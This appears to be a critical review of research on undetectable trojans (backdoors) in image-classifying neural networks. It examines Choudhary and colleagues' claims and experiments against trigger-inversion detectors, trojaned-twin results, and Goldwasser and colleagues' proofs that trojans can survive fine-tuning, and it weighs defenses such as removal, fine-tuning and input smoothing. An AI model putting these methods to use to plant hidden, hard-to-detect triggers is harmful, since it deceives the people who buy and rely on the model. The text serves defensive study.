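Choudhary and colleagues answer that a detector should judge what a network does. If the noise is small enough, the reference classifies inputs as the original does and is just as clean. For example, if the two highest class scores are 9 and 5, noise that moves each score by less than 2 can't change which class scores highest. A detector that flags the trojaned network must then flag the harmless reference about equally often. In their experiments, the reference agreed with the original on 97.2% to 99.97% of test images, and its accuracy differed by at most 0.24 percentage points.

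This is a good answer if the defender only wants to know whether a trojan is present. But a buyer may also reject a network because somebody has tampered with it. The theorem does not rule out a test that detects the added noise, and if honest suppliers do not add such noise, that test would catch the trojaned network and raise few false alarms in practice.

Eggen and colleagues tried to avoid artificial noise by strengthening a direction that a trained network already uses to separate two classes. They can only conjecture that their trojans are undetectable, since a proof would probably need a description of trained weights that is still missing. Neural Cleanse missed the trojan in all 16 combinations of network, dataset and class pair that they tested. This is weak evidence that the trojans are undetectable, because Neural Cleanse looks for a pattern that moves inputs from every class,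 while their trojan moves inputs from one source class to another. In one case the trigger already worked 96% of the time on the clean network, so the trojan added only four percentage points.

### What the experiments found

Choudhary and colleagues tested their attack on ten networks for each combination of three architectures and three datasets. The architectures were ConvNet, a small convolutional network; ResNet-18, a larger one; and ViT, a vision transformer. One of the datasets, SVHN, contains photographs of house numbers.

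| Dataset | Network | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ConvNet | 80.2% | 74.1% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 86.8% | 78.3% | 93.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | ViT | 97.5% | 97.3% | 99.6% |
| SVHN | ConvNet | 91.1% | 85.2% | 75.5% |
| SVHN | ResNet-18 | 94.3% | 85.2% | 80.4% |
| SVHN | ViT | 96.9% | 95.5% | 95.5% |
| GTSRB | ConvNet | 88.7% | 80.8% | 75.0% |
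| GTSRB | ResNet-18 | 94.4% | 87.4% | 60.8% |
| GTSRB | ViT | 98.0% | 97.6% | 70.8% |

The paper gives the loss of accuracy as 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points, but the figures in its table range from 0.2 to 9.1. Only two of the nine combinations would have met the 97% success rate that the 2022 challenge required.

They then ran three trigger-inversion detectors on 90 trojaned networks and 90 noisy references:

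| Detector | Trojaned networks flagged | References flagged | Mean advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 30 | 31 | 0.14 |
| FeatureRE | 29 | 28 | 0.01 |
| Unicorn | 28 | 15 | 0.21 |

The overall mean advantage was 0.12, which Choudhary and colleagues call close to random guessing. For Neural Cleanse, the average overstates performance because they calculated the advantage separately for each combination and ignored its sign. Chance differences between two sets of ten networks therefore could not cancel out. Measured this way, a detector that flagged 30% of networks at random would average about 0.16. Unicorn did somewhat better than chance overall, and its advantage reached 0.50 in two of the nine combinations.

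FeatureRE's result is almost uninformative because, in eight of the nine combinations, it flagged either all the networks, trojaned and clean, or none of them. The experiments also did not include ordinary trojans in the same networks, which would have shown whether any of the three detectors worked there.

Choudhary and colleagues did not test MNTD or a trained weight classifier. They argue that testing adaptive detectors is unnecessary because the theorem covers any efficient detector, even one designed with full knowledge of the attack. Their argument holds only if the networks in the experiments meet the theorem's conditions.

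### A simple test that the theorem should rule out

The accuracy figures suggest that these trojans are not hidden from every efficient detector. The noise barely affected accuracy, but the hidden signal lowered it by seven to nine points in the ResNet-18 networks. If the accuracies follow normal distributions with the reported means and spreads, ranking these networks by accuracy alone would give an AUROC of about 96% to 98% against the noisy references. Measuring accuracy is efficient, and the detector in the game has the data to do it. A real buyer who didn't know what accuracy to expect might still accept a network that scored 85%.

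The size of the hidden signal explains the discrepancy. In the ResNet-18 networks, θ was 419 to 1,164 times k, and k was 22, so the signal's variance was at least 9,200 times that of the noise in any one direction. Each output neuron has 512 incoming weights, so the noise's total variance across those weights is only 512 times its variance in one direction. The proof is supposed to hold even against a defender who has the original weights. Such a defender could measure how far a network's weights are from the originals, and the average squared distance would be at least 19 times as large in a trojaned network as in a noisy reference.

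Choudhary and colleagues argue that their settings are compatible with the theorem because θ did not grow faster than k from one architecture to the next. That may be enough in the limit of infinitely wide layers. But with ten output neurons, k·√(log d / 10), taken literally, would not reach 419 times k until a layer had about 10⁷⁶²⁰⁰⁰ inputs. The theorem therefore offers no real assurance about the networks they tested.

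This does not refute the theorem or show that a trained weight classifier would succeed. Each network has its own random secret direction, so the changes would not line up across networks as a linear classifier requires. But a strong signal might alter summary statistics such as the spread of the final layer's weights. A weaker signal would be harder to detect, but the trigger might stop working reliably. The experiments do not show whether any setting gives both a working trojan and useful protection from detection at realistic sizes.

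### What trojaned twins prove

Zheng and colleagues' "trojaned twin" theorem concerns models close to the one that best fits a clean training set. They call a trigger a universal trojan trigger if it misleads at least one of these models. The theorem states that, with enough training data and under mild assumptions about the available models, such a trigger exists with high probability. This result is sometimes relevant to whether a trojan can be hidden from every efficient detector, but it doesn't prove that one can.

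A close match in ordinary behaviour therefore can't rule out a trojan. But the theorem does not limit what a detector could learn from the weights or from a search for triggers. The existence of one twin also does not show that a collection of twins would look like a collection of clean networks. Zheng and colleagues reported resistance to the detectors they tried, but this is an empirical result that does not follow from the theorem.

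### Removing trojans without detecting them

Choudhary and colleagues conclude that defenders should work on removing trojans without first detecting them. A buyer could apply such a method to every network. The case for this approach doesn't depend entirely on their theorem, since a reliable removal method that takes little compute would be useful even if most trojans were detectable.

In these experiments, fine-tuning the final layers on a few hundred clean images for 20 epochs gave mixed results against trojans. The attack success rate on SVHN fell from 80% to 3% for ResNet-18, but only from 76% to 71% for ConvNet. On CIFAR-10, the trojans in ConvNet and ViT still worked more than 99% of the time. Clean accuracy recovered quickly, which could mislead a buyer into thinking the trojan was gone.

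Goldwasser and colleagues prove that an attacker can make fine-tuning useless. The attacker can convert any neural network into one of similar size that gives the same outputs but does not change under gradient descent, the usual training method. A buyer would presumably notice that fine-tuning had no effect, but the trojan would remain.

They also consider checking the training itself by having the supplier prove mathematically that it ran an agreed procedure on agreed data. The supplier would also have to prove that it generated its random numbers honestly, because their white-box attacks tamper only with those numbers. This is demanding, and much harder to arrange when the buyer relies on the supplier to decide how to train the network.

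Another option is to add random noise to each input several times and average the network's outputs. Nearby inputs then get similar answers, so a small trigger loses its effect regardless of the network's weights. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that this works under certain smoothness conditions, provided the noise is much larger than the trigger's change to the input. But more noise makes the network less accurate, and an attacker who knows how much noise the buyer will add can choose a larger trigger.
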